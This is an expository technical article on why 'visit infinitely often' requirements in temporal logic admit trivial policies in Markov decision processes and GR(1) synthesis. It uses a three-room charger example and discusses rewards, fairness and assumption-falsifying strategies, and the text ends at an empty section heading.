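# Why "visit infinitely often" requirements allow trivial policies, and how rewards and constraints change the optimum

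## Background: temporal logic, decision processes and a three-room example

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a way to verify computer programs. Roboticists have since adopted it to specify tasks, as have researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Many of these tasks involve returning to the same place repeatedly. A patrol robot should keep returning to each checkpoint, for example, and a cleaning robot to its charger. LTL expresses this as a requirement to visit the place infinitely often. The requirement doesn't restrict what the agent does between visits, so an agent with no other goal can satisfy it by driving to the charger and staying there forever.

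### Runs and formulas

An LTL formula is true or false of a run, which is an infinite sequence of time steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step, certain basic facts hold, such as "the agent is at the charger". Logicians call these facts atomic propositions. By convention, a program that halts repeats its last state forever, so its run is also infinite.

Let c stand for "the agent is at the charger". Then X c ("next") holds if c is true at the next step, F c ("finally") if c is true now or at some later step, and G c ("globally") if c is true now and at every later step. Many papers write ◇ for F and □ for G. The formula p U q ("until") holds if q is true now or at some later step and p is true at every step before that.

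The operators can be nested, and their order matters. GF c requires that at every step of the run, the agent is at the charger or will visit it later. If a run contained only finitely many visits, F c would fail at the step after the last one, so GF c holds exactly when there are infinitely many. FG c is stronger because it requires the agent to stay at the charger forever from some step on. A run that alternates forever between the charger and the corridor satisfies GF c but violates FG c.

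Most requirements in practice follow one of a few patterns. In the table, d is a dangerous place, p is a request, ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

| Pattern | Formula | A run satisfies it when |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬d | the agent never enters d |
| Reachability | F c | the agent visits the charger at least once |
| Recurrence | GF c | the agent visits the charger infinitely often |
| Persistence | FG c | the agent is at the charger at every step from some point on |
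| Response | G(p → F c) | after each request, at once or later, a visit to the charger follows |

The names of these patterns vary between papers. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) uses "guarantee" for the reachability pattern, and *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses "progress" as a second name for recurrence. In the narrow sense, a recurrence requirement is a formula GF a for some condition a. It is also commonly called a Büchi condition, after the automata described below.

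Recurrence and persistence also have a wider sense, which goes back to Zohar Manna and Pnueli. *A Simple Rewrite System for the Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a property a recurrence property if there is a set L of finite histories such that a run has the property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings belong to L. For persistence, all but finitely many beginnings must belong to L. For GF c, L contains the histories that end at the charger. The response pattern is also a recurrence property, where L contains the histories with no unanswered request. Every LTL formula is equivalent to a combination of recurrence and persistence properties joined by "and" and "or", so any oddity of recurrence affects more than a small part of the logic.

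A run violates the safety requirement G ¬d at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. No finite number of steps is enough to violate the recurrence requirement GF c, because even after a million steps without a charge, the agent can still visit the charger infinitely often. For the same reason, adding or removing finitely many steps at the start of a run never changes whether it satisfies GF c.

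Robotics offers good evidence that GF is the usual way to write "keep visiting". *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) collects 245 natural-language mission requirements from a review of 306 papers in four robotics venues and distills them into 22 patterns. The Patrolling pattern, "Keep visiting a set of locations, but not in a particular order", is a conjunction of recurrence requirements, GF l₁ ∧ GF l₂ ∧ …, with one for each location. With three locations, a robot that ends up looping through l₂, l₃ and l₁ satisfies it, but one that ends up alternating between l₁ and l₃ does not, because it stops visiting l₂. The patterns could express 1,154 of the 1,251 existing specifications used to check the catalogue.

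The catalogue also contains a Sequenced Patrolling pattern, for visiting the locations one after the other. With two locations, its formula is GF(l₁ ∧ F l₂). This is logically equivalent to plain patrolling, because a robot that visits both locations infinitely often always visits l₂ at some point after each visit to l₁. Menghi and colleagues' Strict Ordered Patrolling pattern adds several "until" formulas to impose a real order.

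### Kinds of fairness

Fairness conditions are closely related to recurrence. They come from the theory of concurrent programs, where they are used to exclude runs in which a scheduler ignores one task forever. Let p mean that a task is able to run and q that it does run.

- Unconditional fairness is GF q: the task runs infinitely often.
- Weak fairness is FG p → GF q: if from some point on the task is always able to run, it runs infinitely often.
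- Strong fairness is GF p → GF q: if the task is able to run infinitely often, even with interruptions, it runs infinitely often.

Strong fairness implies weak fairness, since a task that is always able to run from some point on is also able to run infinitely often. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018), a survey of these notions, gives "justice" and "compassion" as older names for weak and strong fairness, and illustrates the difference with a clerk who serves three windows. If the clerk only ever serves window 1, she still satisfies weak fairness, because she can serve nobody else during a transaction, so serving window 2 never becomes continuously possible. She violates strong fairness. But strong fairness can also exclude a clerk who serves the windows in strict rotation, if the customers at window 3 are always waiting when she turns to window 2 and always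 gone when she reaches theirs. Strong fairness also requires more memory. The survey cites a proof by Fischer and Paterson that with n windows a strongly fair clerk needs at least n! memory states, while n are enough for a weakly fair one.

In verification, a fairness condition is an assumption about the system, and the analyst discards the unfair runs, whereas in a specification it is a requirement, and the system's builder must ensure that only fair runs occur. For an agent that chooses its own actions, fairness is a requirement. Van Glabbeek and Höfner also hold that any sensible notion of fairness must allow every finite partial run to continue as a fair one. As noted above, GF c has this property because no finite delay violates it.

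The term "fairness" is used loosely, which causes some confusion. In model checking, a fairness constraint is often a set of states that a fair path must enter infinitely often, and under that usage every GF formula counts as fairness. The Fair Patrolling pattern of Menghi and colleagues instead requires that the numbers of visits to the locations differ by at most one. In the sense that matters for the charger, a fairness requirement is either a recurrence requirement or one of the two conditional forms.

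### Decision processes and the three rooms

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts under uncertainty. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and available action. A labelling lists the atomic propositions that are true in each state, so a path through the MDP is also a run, and each LTL formula is either true or false of it.

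A policy chooses the actions. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses a general definition, in which a policy maps the whole history so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A finite-memory policy depends on the current state and one of finitely many memory values, which it updates at each step by a fixed rule. A deterministic policy never randomises.

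The satisfaction probability of a formula under a fixed policy is the probability that the resulting run satisfies the formula. An optimal policy for the formula maximizes this probability. The end components of the MDP determine where a run can settle in the long term. An end component is a set of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and keep reaching every state in the set. With probability 1, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component.

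An MDP with three rooms in a line is enough to study the charger. The rooms are the charger C, a corridor H and a work site W.

| Room | Available moves |
|---|---|
| C | stay in C, or go to H |
| H | go to C, or go to W |
| W | stay in W, or go to H |

Every move succeeds, so any randomness comes from the policy. The agent cannot stay in H, and it spends exactly one step there each time it crosses between W and C. The proposition c is true only in C, and w ("the agent is at work") only in W. Runs start in W unless stated otherwise. When there is a task reward, the agent receives 1 for each step in W, including step 0, and 0 for every other step.

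A designer probably has in mind a patrol policy that works for k steps in W, passes through H, spends one step in C, and returns through H. Each cycle has length k + 3 and visits the charger once. For k = 3, the run repeats W W W H C H forever. The run satisfies GF c for every finite k ≥ 1.

A patrol policy cannot be both memoryless and deterministic. The agent passes through H in both directions, and the current state alone does not tell it whether it is on the way out or on the way back. One bit of memory settles this. (Strictly, a fixed k above 1 also requires a counter for the steps in W. An agent that instead leaves W with probability 1/k at each step works for k steps on average, and then the one bit is all it needs.)

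In these three rooms, the response formula G(w → F c), which requires a later visit to the charger after every step of work, is equivalent to GF c. If the agent works infinitely often, it must also charge infinitely often to satisfy the response formula. If it stops working, it has only C and H left, and since it cannot stay in H, it must keep entering C anyway.

### Discounted and average reward

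A formula is either true or false of a run, while a reward gives the run a number. Let r₀, r₁, r₂, … be the rewards at successive steps, and let E denote the expected value under the policy. There are two standard ways to add up an infinite sequence of rewards.

The discounted reward is E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so early rewards count most and the sum stays finite. The average reward, called mean payoff in work on games, is the long-run reward per step, which is the limit of E[r₀ + … + r_{N−1}] / N as N grows. The formal definition uses the lower limit because the average does not converge for some policies. The rewards in any finite stretch of a run do not affect the average reward.

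Under the task reward, the patrol policy with k = 3 produces the repeating reward sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, so its average reward is 3/6 = 0.5. With γ = 0.9, its discounted reward is (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) / (1 − 0.9⁶), or about 5.78.

If a reward is the only objective, a finite MDP always has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic, under either criterion. There is some disagreement about which criterion to use. Kazemi and colleagues argue that discounting suits tasks that break up into episodes but not an agent that runs without interruption. A discount factor very close to 1 approximates long-run behaviour, but how close it must be depends on the environment's dynamics, which a learning agent does not know. Learning algorithms also tend to become slow and unstable as γ approaches 1.

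### From formula to automaton

Standard algorithms for MDPs work with goals that depend on the current state and action, whereas the truth of an LTL formula depends on the whole run. The usual approach is to translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run step by step and accepts it if the machine passes through accepting states infinitely often. (Some authors mark accepting transitions instead.) For GF c, the automaton only needs to register visits to the charger. For GF c ∧ GF w, it needs only two main states, "charger next" and "work next", and it accepts if the agent completes the round infinitely often. The product of the MDP and the automaton is a larger MDP whose states are pairs, such as (H, charger next). Each move updates the room by the rules of the MDP and the second component by the rules of the automaton. The agent's run satisfies the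 formula when the paired run visits accepting states infinitely often, so the product reduces every LTL goal to a single recurrence requirement. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) points out that some memoryless deterministic policy on the product reaches the maximum satisfaction probability. The same policy may need memory in the original MDP, and the automaton's state provides it. In the example, "charger next" or "work next" determines which way the agent leaves H.

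If the MDP is known, a planner can compute such a policy by finding the end components of the product that contain an accepting state or transition, then maximising the probability of reaching one of them. Once inside, the agent can keep returning to the accepting state or transition forever.

The reduction can fail for nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible moves on the same input and accept if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance. Büchi automata need nondeterminism for some formulas, such as FG c. In the product, the agent has to make the automaton's choices without seeing the future. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's but has to guess each letter before it arrives. If a fair coin picks the letters, every run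 satisfies the property, but the probability of guessing every letter correctly is 0. The product would therefore give a satisfaction probability of 0 when the true value is 1. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if the product never underestimates the probability in this way, whatever the MDP. Deterministic automata qualify, and so do suitably constructed limit-deterministic ones, which make no more choices after an accepting transition.

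A learning agent can track the room and the automaton's state separately and pair them as it moves, instead of building the product in advance, as *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) notes. The construction therefore also works when the transition probabilities are unknown.

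## Why a recurrence or fairness requirement alone allows trivial policies

In the three rooms, an agent that starts at work, walks to the charger and stays there produces the run W H C C C …, which satisfies GF c. Every patrol policy also satisfies it, for any k. These policies never randomise and every move succeeds, so each satisfies GF c with probability 1. This is the maximum, so all of them are optimal for the formula.

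| Policy | Satisfaction probability of GF c | Long-run share of steps in W |
|---|---|---|
| Go to C and stay | 1 | 0 |
| Go to C, then alternate between C and H | 1 | 0 |
| Patrol with k = 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Pick every move by a fair coin | 1 | 0.33 |
| Patrol with k = 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Patrol with k = 997 | 1 | 0.997 |
| Stay in W | 0 | 1 |

A policy scores below 1 only if it has some chance of permanently stopping its visits to the charger. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) defines the set of all policies that reach the maximum score, then uses a separate cost to choose among them. Without a cost, the problem does not rank the policies in this set.

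The set is infinite, but a short description can cover it. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, give such descriptions for games between a system and its environment. For a Büchi condition, their templates contain rules of the form "if the run is in this place infinitely often, it must take one of these moves infinitely often". In the three rooms, a run satisfies GF c exactly when it obeys two such rules: if it is in W infinitely often, it must leave W infinitely often, and if it is in H infinitely often, it must move from H to C infinitely often. Neither rule contains a number, so neither restricts k.

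### Which policy the solver returns

When policies tie, a solver still has to output one, and which one depends on how the solver constructs it. PRISM, a widely used model checker, can generate an optimal strategy along with the maximum probability, according to its manual page *Strategies*.

Many solvers search for a memoryless deterministic policy, since one is always enough to maximise the probability of a single recurrence requirement. The three rooms have eight such policies, with two choices in each room. To satisfy GF c, the agent must leave W, where it starts, and then turn towards C, so only the choice in C is open. Exactly two policies therefore satisfy the formula, one that stays in C and one that alternates between C and H. Neither returns to work after step 0, so a solver that returns a memoryless deterministic policy for this formula can only return a trivial one.

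*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) uses a randomised construction instead. Once the agent is in a suitable region, it chooses uniformly among the actions that keep it there. In the three rooms this is the coin-flipping policy, which spends a third of its steps in each room. The agent does some work, but only because the layout of the rooms happens to lead it there. Learning algorithms break the tie through the rewards that stand in for the formula.

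### Prefixes and gaps

Two properties of GF formulas cause the tie. The first is that changing finitely many steps at the start of a run never affects whether it satisfies GF c. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this prefix independence, and FG c has it too. The reachability formula F c and the safety formula G ¬d do not. Removing the steps through the only visit to c makes a run that satisfied F c violate it, and adding a step in d at the start makes a run that satisfied G ¬d violate it.

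A prefix-independent objective does not penalize an agent for delay. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017), which studies a family of objectives that includes Büchi conditions, shows that an optimal strategy for a prefix-independent objective achieves the best possible value from every state it visits. In the three rooms, that value is 1 everywhere, however long the agent has gone without charging.

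This matters because real missions are finite. Menghi and colleagues give night surveillance of a building as a common use of their Strict Ordered Patrolling pattern. A robot that parks in a corridor all night violates none of the pattern's formulas, because it could still visit every location in the right order afterwards.

The tie also arises because GF c sets no limit on the gaps between visits. A run with gaps of 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on satisfies GF c, even though the gaps grow without bound. Prefix independence alone would not produce the tie, because the average reward is also prefix-independent but gives different values to the patrols with k = 1 and k = 3.

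Randomised policies can leave very long gaps between visits. Voloshin and colleagues describe a robot that must walk between an office and a coffee room forever. Any policy that gives every action some probability will eventually complete each loop, so their algorithm may return one that takes exponential time per loop. For example, suppose the robot is in a long corridor and steps back with probability 2/3 and forward with probability 1/3. It crosses the corridor infinitely often with probability 1, but the expected time for one crossing roughly doubles with every room added. Voloshin and colleagues suggest putting explicit time limits into the formula or using costs to favour quick returns.

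### The end-component algorithm

The tie is easy to see in the standard algorithm for maximising satisfaction probability, which runs on the product of the MDP and the automaton. For GF c, a one-state automaton is enough, so the product's states are just the three rooms.

1. **Find the maximal end components.** An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, describe the classical procedure. It divides the states into groups whose members can all reach one another, then deletes every state-action pair that has any chance of leaving its group. Deletions can break a group apart, so the procedure repeats until there is nothing left to delete.
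2. **Keep the accepting ones.** These are the maximal end components that contain a target state.
3. **Maximise the probability of reaching one of them.** Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, split this step in two. An analysis of the graph identifies the states where the probability is 0 or 1, and a numerical method such as linear programming or value iteration computes the rest.
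4. **Choose a policy inside.** Any policy that stays in the component and keeps returning to the target will do.

Step 3 gives the right answer because, with probability 1, a run settles in an end component, and every end component lies inside a single maximal one. A run can visit the target infinitely often only if it settles in a maximal end component that contains the target, so the satisfaction probability cannot exceed the probability of reaching one. The agent can attain this bound by choosing uniformly among the component's actions once it arrives, which, as Wagner and colleagues note, visits each of the component's states infinitely often with probability 1.

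The three rooms form one maximal end component, which contains both C and the starting room. Step 3 therefore gives a probability of 1 before the agent has moved. When to charge is decided entirely in step 4, where the formula no longer distinguishes between policies. Step 1 adds no ambiguity, since every MDP has exactly one decomposition into maximal end components. The earlier steps also take most of the computing effort. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) reports that, given the decomposition, the states from which an agent can reach a target with probability 1 can be found in linear time, while no linear-time algorithm was known for the decomposition itself.

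Wagner and colleagues make this loss of detail explicit by collapsing each maximal end component into a single state. The new state keeps the actions that might leave the component and gains one action, "stay", which commits the agent to remaining in the component forever. The three rooms collapse into one state whose only action is "stay", so sitting at the charger and patrolling with k = 997 become the same action.

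Maximisation does distinguish between policies when an action risks permanent failure. Suppose the agent can also haul crates in W, and each haul has a 1% chance of permanently breaking the agent. Hauling can lead out of the group {C, H, W}, so step 1 deletes it. An agent that hauls ten times and then never hauls again has a satisfaction probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and one that keeps hauling forever has a satisfaction probability of 0. If the designer wanted the crates hauled, maximising the probability of GF c rules that out, because the idle policy is strictly better than any policy that hauls.

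### Trivial solutions by pattern

Each of the common recurrence and fairness patterns has its own way out. In the table, h means "the agent is in the corridor".

| Formula | Trivial policy | Example in the three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| GF a | Go to a and stay there | GF c: go to C and stay |
| GF a ∧ GF b | Repeat the shortest loop through a and b | GF c ∧ GF w: repeat W H C H |
| GF p → GF q | Make p stop occurring | GF h → GF c: stay in W |
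| G(p → F q) | Keep q true at all times, or prevent p | G(w → F c): go to C and stay |

Under GF c ∧ GF w, the agent can no longer settle in one room. The shortest loop is the patrol with k = 1, which has period 4, so the agent spends a quarter of its steps at work. Whether that is enough depends on the job. If a useful piece of work takes ten consecutive steps in W, an agent on this loop never finishes one. The tie also remains, because an agent that sits at the charger for a thousand steps between single steps of work satisfies the formula equally well. Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which a memoryless deterministic policy visits only one of two targets infinitely often, while a policy that alternates between them visits both infinitely often.

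The strong fairness formula GF h → GF c is a natural way to write "if the agent has the chance to charge infinitely often, it charges infinitely often", since the charger is one move away from H. An agent that stays in W never has the chance, so it satisfies the formula without ever charging. The weak fairness formula, FG h → GF c, requires even less. The agent cannot remain in H for two steps in a row, so FG h is false on every run and every policy satisfies the formula. This includes a policy that alternates between W and H forever and never charges, even though the agent is next to the charger every other step.

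The two rules given earlier show how a fairness requirement differs from GF c. The rule about H is a strong fairness condition, which the agent can satisfy trivially by staying in W, and the rule about W prevents this. A designer who writes a fairness requirement therefore needs some other reason to believe that its trigger will keep occurring. Even when the environment controls the trigger, the agent may be able to influence it, which is how some synthesised systems make the assumptions about their environment false.

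The response formula G(w → F c) does not require a separate charger visit for each step of work, because a single visit answers every earlier occurrence of w. An agent can therefore go to C once and stay there. From then on, c is always true and w is never true, and either condition is enough to satisfy the formula. If the agent starts in C and stays there, w never occurs. This is the simplest case of vacuous satisfaction, in which part of a formula plays no role in making it true. When requests come from outside, such as parcels arriving at a counter, the agent cannot prevent them, but it can satisfy the formula by staying permanently at the place where they count as answered.

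Ties like this also occur without recurrence. In a Pacman experiment by Voloshin and colleagues, the agent had to collect food eventually and always avoid a ghost. The resulting policy collected the food quickly and then stayed close to the ghost without touching it, since keeping farther away would not have satisfied the formula any better. Kwiatkowska and Parker also note that once their robot has reached a goal it had to visit once, any action is acceptable there. Ties are a bigger problem for recurrence because people who write GF formulas usually want the behaviour to continue for as long as the system runs.

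### When staying is impossible

An agent can stay at the target forever only if some action there keeps it in place with probability 1, so that the target state and that action form an end component by themselves. Some targets have no such action.

**The agent cannot hold the target.** Kwiatkowska and Parker's robot moves on a 3 × 2 grid, and its formula requires it to avoid a hazard and visit a goal square infinitely often. The maximum satisfaction probability is only 0.1, which is the probability that a first move south takes the robot to the square next to the goal. The robot cannot stop on the goal, so it then moves east and west between that square and the goal forever, which is the shortest loop available. Removing the "stay" move from C has the same effect in the three rooms: the agent alternates between C and H, but does no more work than before.

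**Random transitions can push the agent away from the charger.** Suppose staying in C fails one time in ten and leaves the agent in H, and a move from H to C fails one time in five and takes it to W. An agent that always heads straight back to the charger then spends about 2% of its steps at work by accident. Stronger disturbances can make the requirement impossible to satisfy. If every step in C carried a 1% risk of permanent breakdown, every policy would visit C infinitely often with probability 0, so policies that never charge would do as well as any other.

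Adding the conjunct GF w forces the agent to leave the charger, C. Adding G(c → X ¬c) does too, because it forbids two consecutive steps in C, but the agent can satisfy it by alternating between C and H.

To tell whether a formula forces the agent to keep working, it is more useful to check the end components in which the agent can satisfy it than to ask whether the agent can stay still. The formula forces continued work only if all of those end components contain W. In the original three rooms, the sets of rooms that form end components are {C}, {W}, {C, H}, {H, W} and {C, H, W}. The agent can satisfy GF c in {C} or {C, H}, neither of which contains W, so GF c does not force any work. It can satisfy GF c ∧ GF w only in {C, H, W}, so it must work infinitely often. The test cannot establish how often, because a patrol with any k and a policy that mostly sits in C can both use that end component.

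### Is the policy wrong, or the formula?

One interpretation is that the idle agent is correct and the formula is incomplete, so the remedy is to specify the rest of the task. Voloshin and colleagues take roughly this view of LTL in general. They regard its specificity as both a strength and a potential drawback, because a formula that only requires something to happen eventually does not make speed part of the task.

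In the charger example, adding requirements to the formula helps only up to a point. GF c ∧ GF w requires the agent to work, and adding G((¬w ∧ X w) → XX(w ∧ X w)) makes every new visit to W last at least three steps. The shortest loop is now W W W H C H, which spends half its time at work. But the agent may still sit at the charger for a thousand steps between trips, and each new restriction needs another conjunct. LTL cannot express "as much work as possible", so a designer who wants that can at best work out a good schedule by hand and write it into the formula.

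Alternatively, GF c can be read as a side condition on some other task. Wagner and colleagues use the charger this way in their motivating example, where an agent maximises the probability of repeatedly servicing a set of locations while guaranteeing a minimum probability of repeatedly returning to a charging station. This is closer to what people want from a charger, since they charge a robot so that it can do other work. It also rules out the idle policy, because an agent that stays in C scores 0 on the servicing objective.

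Wagner and colleagues' version does not necessarily remove the tie, though. In the three rooms, it maximises the probability of GF w subject to a lower bound on the probability of GF c. Every patrol policy satisfies both GF w and GF c with probability 1, so k remains open. To distinguish one patrol from another, the main objective has to measure how much work the agent does, as the task reward does.

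Which reading fits depends on why the visits matter. For a surveillance robot, the visits are the whole task, so a formula that lets the robot spend all night in a corridor is missing a requirement on how often it visits. For the charger, the side-condition reading is more convincing, but GF c is a poor side condition too. If a full battery lasts 20 steps, the agent must charge at least every 20 steps, which restricts the patrol policy to k ≤ 17. The patrol with k = 18 still satisfies GF c with probability 1, because the three-room model doesn't include a battery.

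## Trivial strategies in reactive synthesis

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a system from a formula. It treats everything the system doesn't control as an opponent, where an MDP would treat it as chance, so the system must satisfy the formula however its environment behaves. Sitting at the charger and patrolling still tie, and there is a new kind of trivial solution. Few systems can do their job in an arbitrary environment, so designers write down assumptions about the environment. If the system can make one of those assumptions false, it no longer has to do its job.

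### Recurring assumptions and recurring guarantees

The designer divides the signals into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the system sets. The environment and the system take turns forever, producing a run. A strategy for the system chooses each output based on the history so far, and it wins if every run it allows satisfies the formula. A formula is realizable if the system has a winning strategy.

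For full LTL, the time needed to find one can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Many tools therefore accept only a fragment called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language for this fragment, lists its parts. Each side has conditions on the initial state, safety conditions on every step, and "justice" conditions that must hold infinitely often. (A justice condition here is simply a GF formula. The weak fairness condition FG p → GF q also fits, because it is equivalent to GF(¬p ∨ q).) Without the initial and safety conditions, a GR(1) specification has the form

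(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

where the a's are assumptions about the environment and the g's are guarantees by the system. A run satisfies the formula if every g recurs forever, or if at least one a stops recurring.

The GR(1) fragment is less restrictive than it looks. For example, a response requirement becomes a GF condition once an extra variable records whether a request is still open. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) uses such variables to specify a real Lego robot that carries cargo between stations. The running time of GR(1) synthesis grows as nmN², where N is the number of states. One version of the robot's specification had 23 Boolean variables, which makes N about 8 million. The solver still produced a controller with 3,412 states in about two seconds, because it manipulates whole sets of states at once.

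The forklift's main guarantee was GF(drop ∨ emergency stop ∨ low obstacle). The last two alternatives excuse the robot from delivering when circumstances prevent it. But they also allow it to satisfy the formula by staying in front of a low obstacle forever, without delivering anything.

### What the solver's strategy does between goals

A GR(1) solver finds the states from which the system can win by recomputing sets of states until they stop changing. For one assumption a and one guarantee g, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give the standard computation as a formula with three nested loops:

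νZ. μY. νX. (g ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬a ∩ Pre(X))

Here a and g stand for the sets of states where they are true, and Pre(S) is the set of states from which the system can force the next state into S. A set marked ν starts with every state and shrinks, while a set marked μ starts empty and grows.

- Z holds the candidate winning states. A goal state stays in Z only if the system can remain in Z afterwards, so that it can pursue the goal again.
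- Y grows in layers around the goal. A state joins a layer if the system can force the next state into an earlier one.
- X adds states to the current layer in which a is false. From these states, the system can keep a false until it reaches the goal or an earlier layer, and it may do so forever.

Under this strategy, the system moves to an earlier layer when it can and otherwise waits in its current layer for *a* to occur. Whenever *a* occurs outside a goal state, the system can move at least one layer closer to the goal. There are finitely many layers, so if *a* occurs infinitely often, the system reaches the goal infinitely often. With several guarantees, the solver computes layers for each one. The strategy stores the current goal and switches to the next when the system reaches the current one.

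The three rooms have no opponent and no assumption, so the layers for GF c are distances from the charger: C, then H, then W. The strategy goes to C, and from there it may make any move that stays in Z, which contains all three rooms. If it moves to H, its next move must be back to C. This allows only the two trivial policies from the previous section. With the guarantees GF c and GF w, the strategy heads for each room in turn and repeats W H C H. The computation selects moves only for getting nearer to the next goal or waiting for the environment, and doesn't account for useful activity between goals.

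### Winning by making an assumption false

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares the problem to a coach who promises a team's owners to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by working hard for a win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Similarly, a system can satisfy an implication between assumptions and guarantees by making the assumptions fail. The implication counts only one outcome as a failure, where the assumptions hold and the guarantees don't, and ranks the other three equally.

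A door added to the three rooms is enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose there is a door between the corridor and the charger, and the environment controls it. The door swings into the corridor, so it cannot open while the agent is standing in H. Once open, it stays open until the agent has gone through. The agent may now stop in H, and the run starts with the agent there and the door shut. Since the agent cannot charge or get back to work if the door stays shut forever, the designer assumes that it opens infinitely often:

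GF open → (GF c ∧ GF w)

The designer intends a patrol in which the agent goes to W, works until the door opens, walks through H to C, charges until the door opens again, and returns. This strategy wins because the environment can stop it only by keeping the door shut forever, which violates the assumption.

But the agent can also win by never moving. As long as it stands in H, the door cannot open, so GF open is false and the implication is true, even though the agent does no work and never charges.

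The nested loops explain why a solver might return this strategy. With the agent in H and the door shut, the agent can keep "open" false forever, so X places this state in the first layer. That layer also contains the states from which the agent can force a visit to the goal without help from the door. As Majumdar and colleagues point out, the standard ranking doesn't distinguish states where the system can force its goal from states where it can only keep the assumption false.

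Existing tools return such strategies. Majumdar and colleagues set up a maze with three columns and two rows, in which walls allow movement between the rows only in the middle column. A robot has to visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often, and the specification assumes that a moving obstacle will visit the other two corners infinitely often. In the strategy produced by slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, the robot waits for the obstacle to move to the upper row, then drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer visit that corner, which violates the assumption, so the robot meets the specification without visiting its own corners infinitely often. If the obstacle is slow to move at the start, the robot instead parks in the middle column and blocks the passage.

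GR(1) tools usually prevent some of this by applying a stricter reading of the implication, under which the system loses if it violates a safety guarantee before the environment has violated a safety assumption. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a server that has to grant every request in the next step. The environment is assumed to make infinitely many requests and never to repeat one before a grant. Under the plain implication, the server can win by granting nothing, because after the first request the environment must either stop making requests or repeat one, and both violate an assumption. Under the stricter reading, the same strategy loses one step after the first request.

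The protection disappears if the guarantee only requires a grant eventually. The server can then withhold grants forever without violating the guarantee at any definite step, so it never violates it "before" the assumption fails. The stricter reading therefore doesn't protect the recurring guarantees at issue here.

### Assumptions that the system cannot break

A designer can avoid the problem by making only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the system does. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli call such a specification "well-separated". A designer can test for this by replacing the guarantees with an impossible one, such as GF false, and solving the game again. The system can then win only by making an assumption false. If it wins from any reachable state, the specification isn't well-separated. The door specification fails this test at the first state, where the agent wins by standing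 still.

A small change to the assumption fixes this. GF(open ∨ h), where h means that the agent is in the corridor, requires the door to open infinitely often unless the agent stays in the corridor or keeps returning to it. The environment can always satisfy this assumption, because it can open the door whenever the agent is somewhere else. An agent that blocks the door now makes the assumption true, so it must meet the guarantees, and it fails to. The intended patrol still wins, because h is false while the agent waits in W or C, so the door must eventually open.

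Maoz and Ringert wrote exceptions of this kind into the assumptions for their forklift robot. One assumption is that when the robot is turning or backing up, it will eventually have a clear view unless it stops or drives forward. Without the exception, the robot could break the assumption by turning towards an obstacle and stopping.

*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an algorithm that takes a specification no system can satisfy and computes an environment assumption that makes it realizable. The environment must be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system outputs, so the system cannot force a violation. In the paper's example, a server must eventually grant every request but may not grant anything in the step after a "cancel" signal, which is impossible if the environment always cancels. The assumption GF ¬cancel makes the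 specification realizable, and the server cannot falsify it because only the environment controls the signal. Chatterjee and colleagues consider even this assumption stronger than necessary, because it restricts the environment when nobody has made a request. They also show that finding the smallest set of fairness assumptions is NP-hard, although a set from which nothing can be removed is easier to find.

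Requiring such assumptions rules out some specifications that have good solutions, including the maze. An obstacle can't be sure of reaching its corners if the robot stays in one forever, even though the two can share the maze. Bloem and colleagues discuss a similar test, which swaps the players' roles and checks whether the environment can enforce its own assumptions. They call this condition "rather strong".

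Well-separation also doesn't break the original tie. Under the repaired door specification, the agent can still sit at the charger for a thousand steps between single steps of work. Later revisions of the specification can allow more trivial strategies. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) represents a specification as a set of assumptions and a set of guarantees, so that versions with some formulas removed or weakened can be compared. Weakening the assumption GF open to GF(open ∨ h) took a trivial strategy away, but removing a guarantee never does, because every strategy that won before still wins. For example, if a revision drops GF w from the door specification, the agent can stay at the charger forever.

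### Environmentally-friendly synthesis

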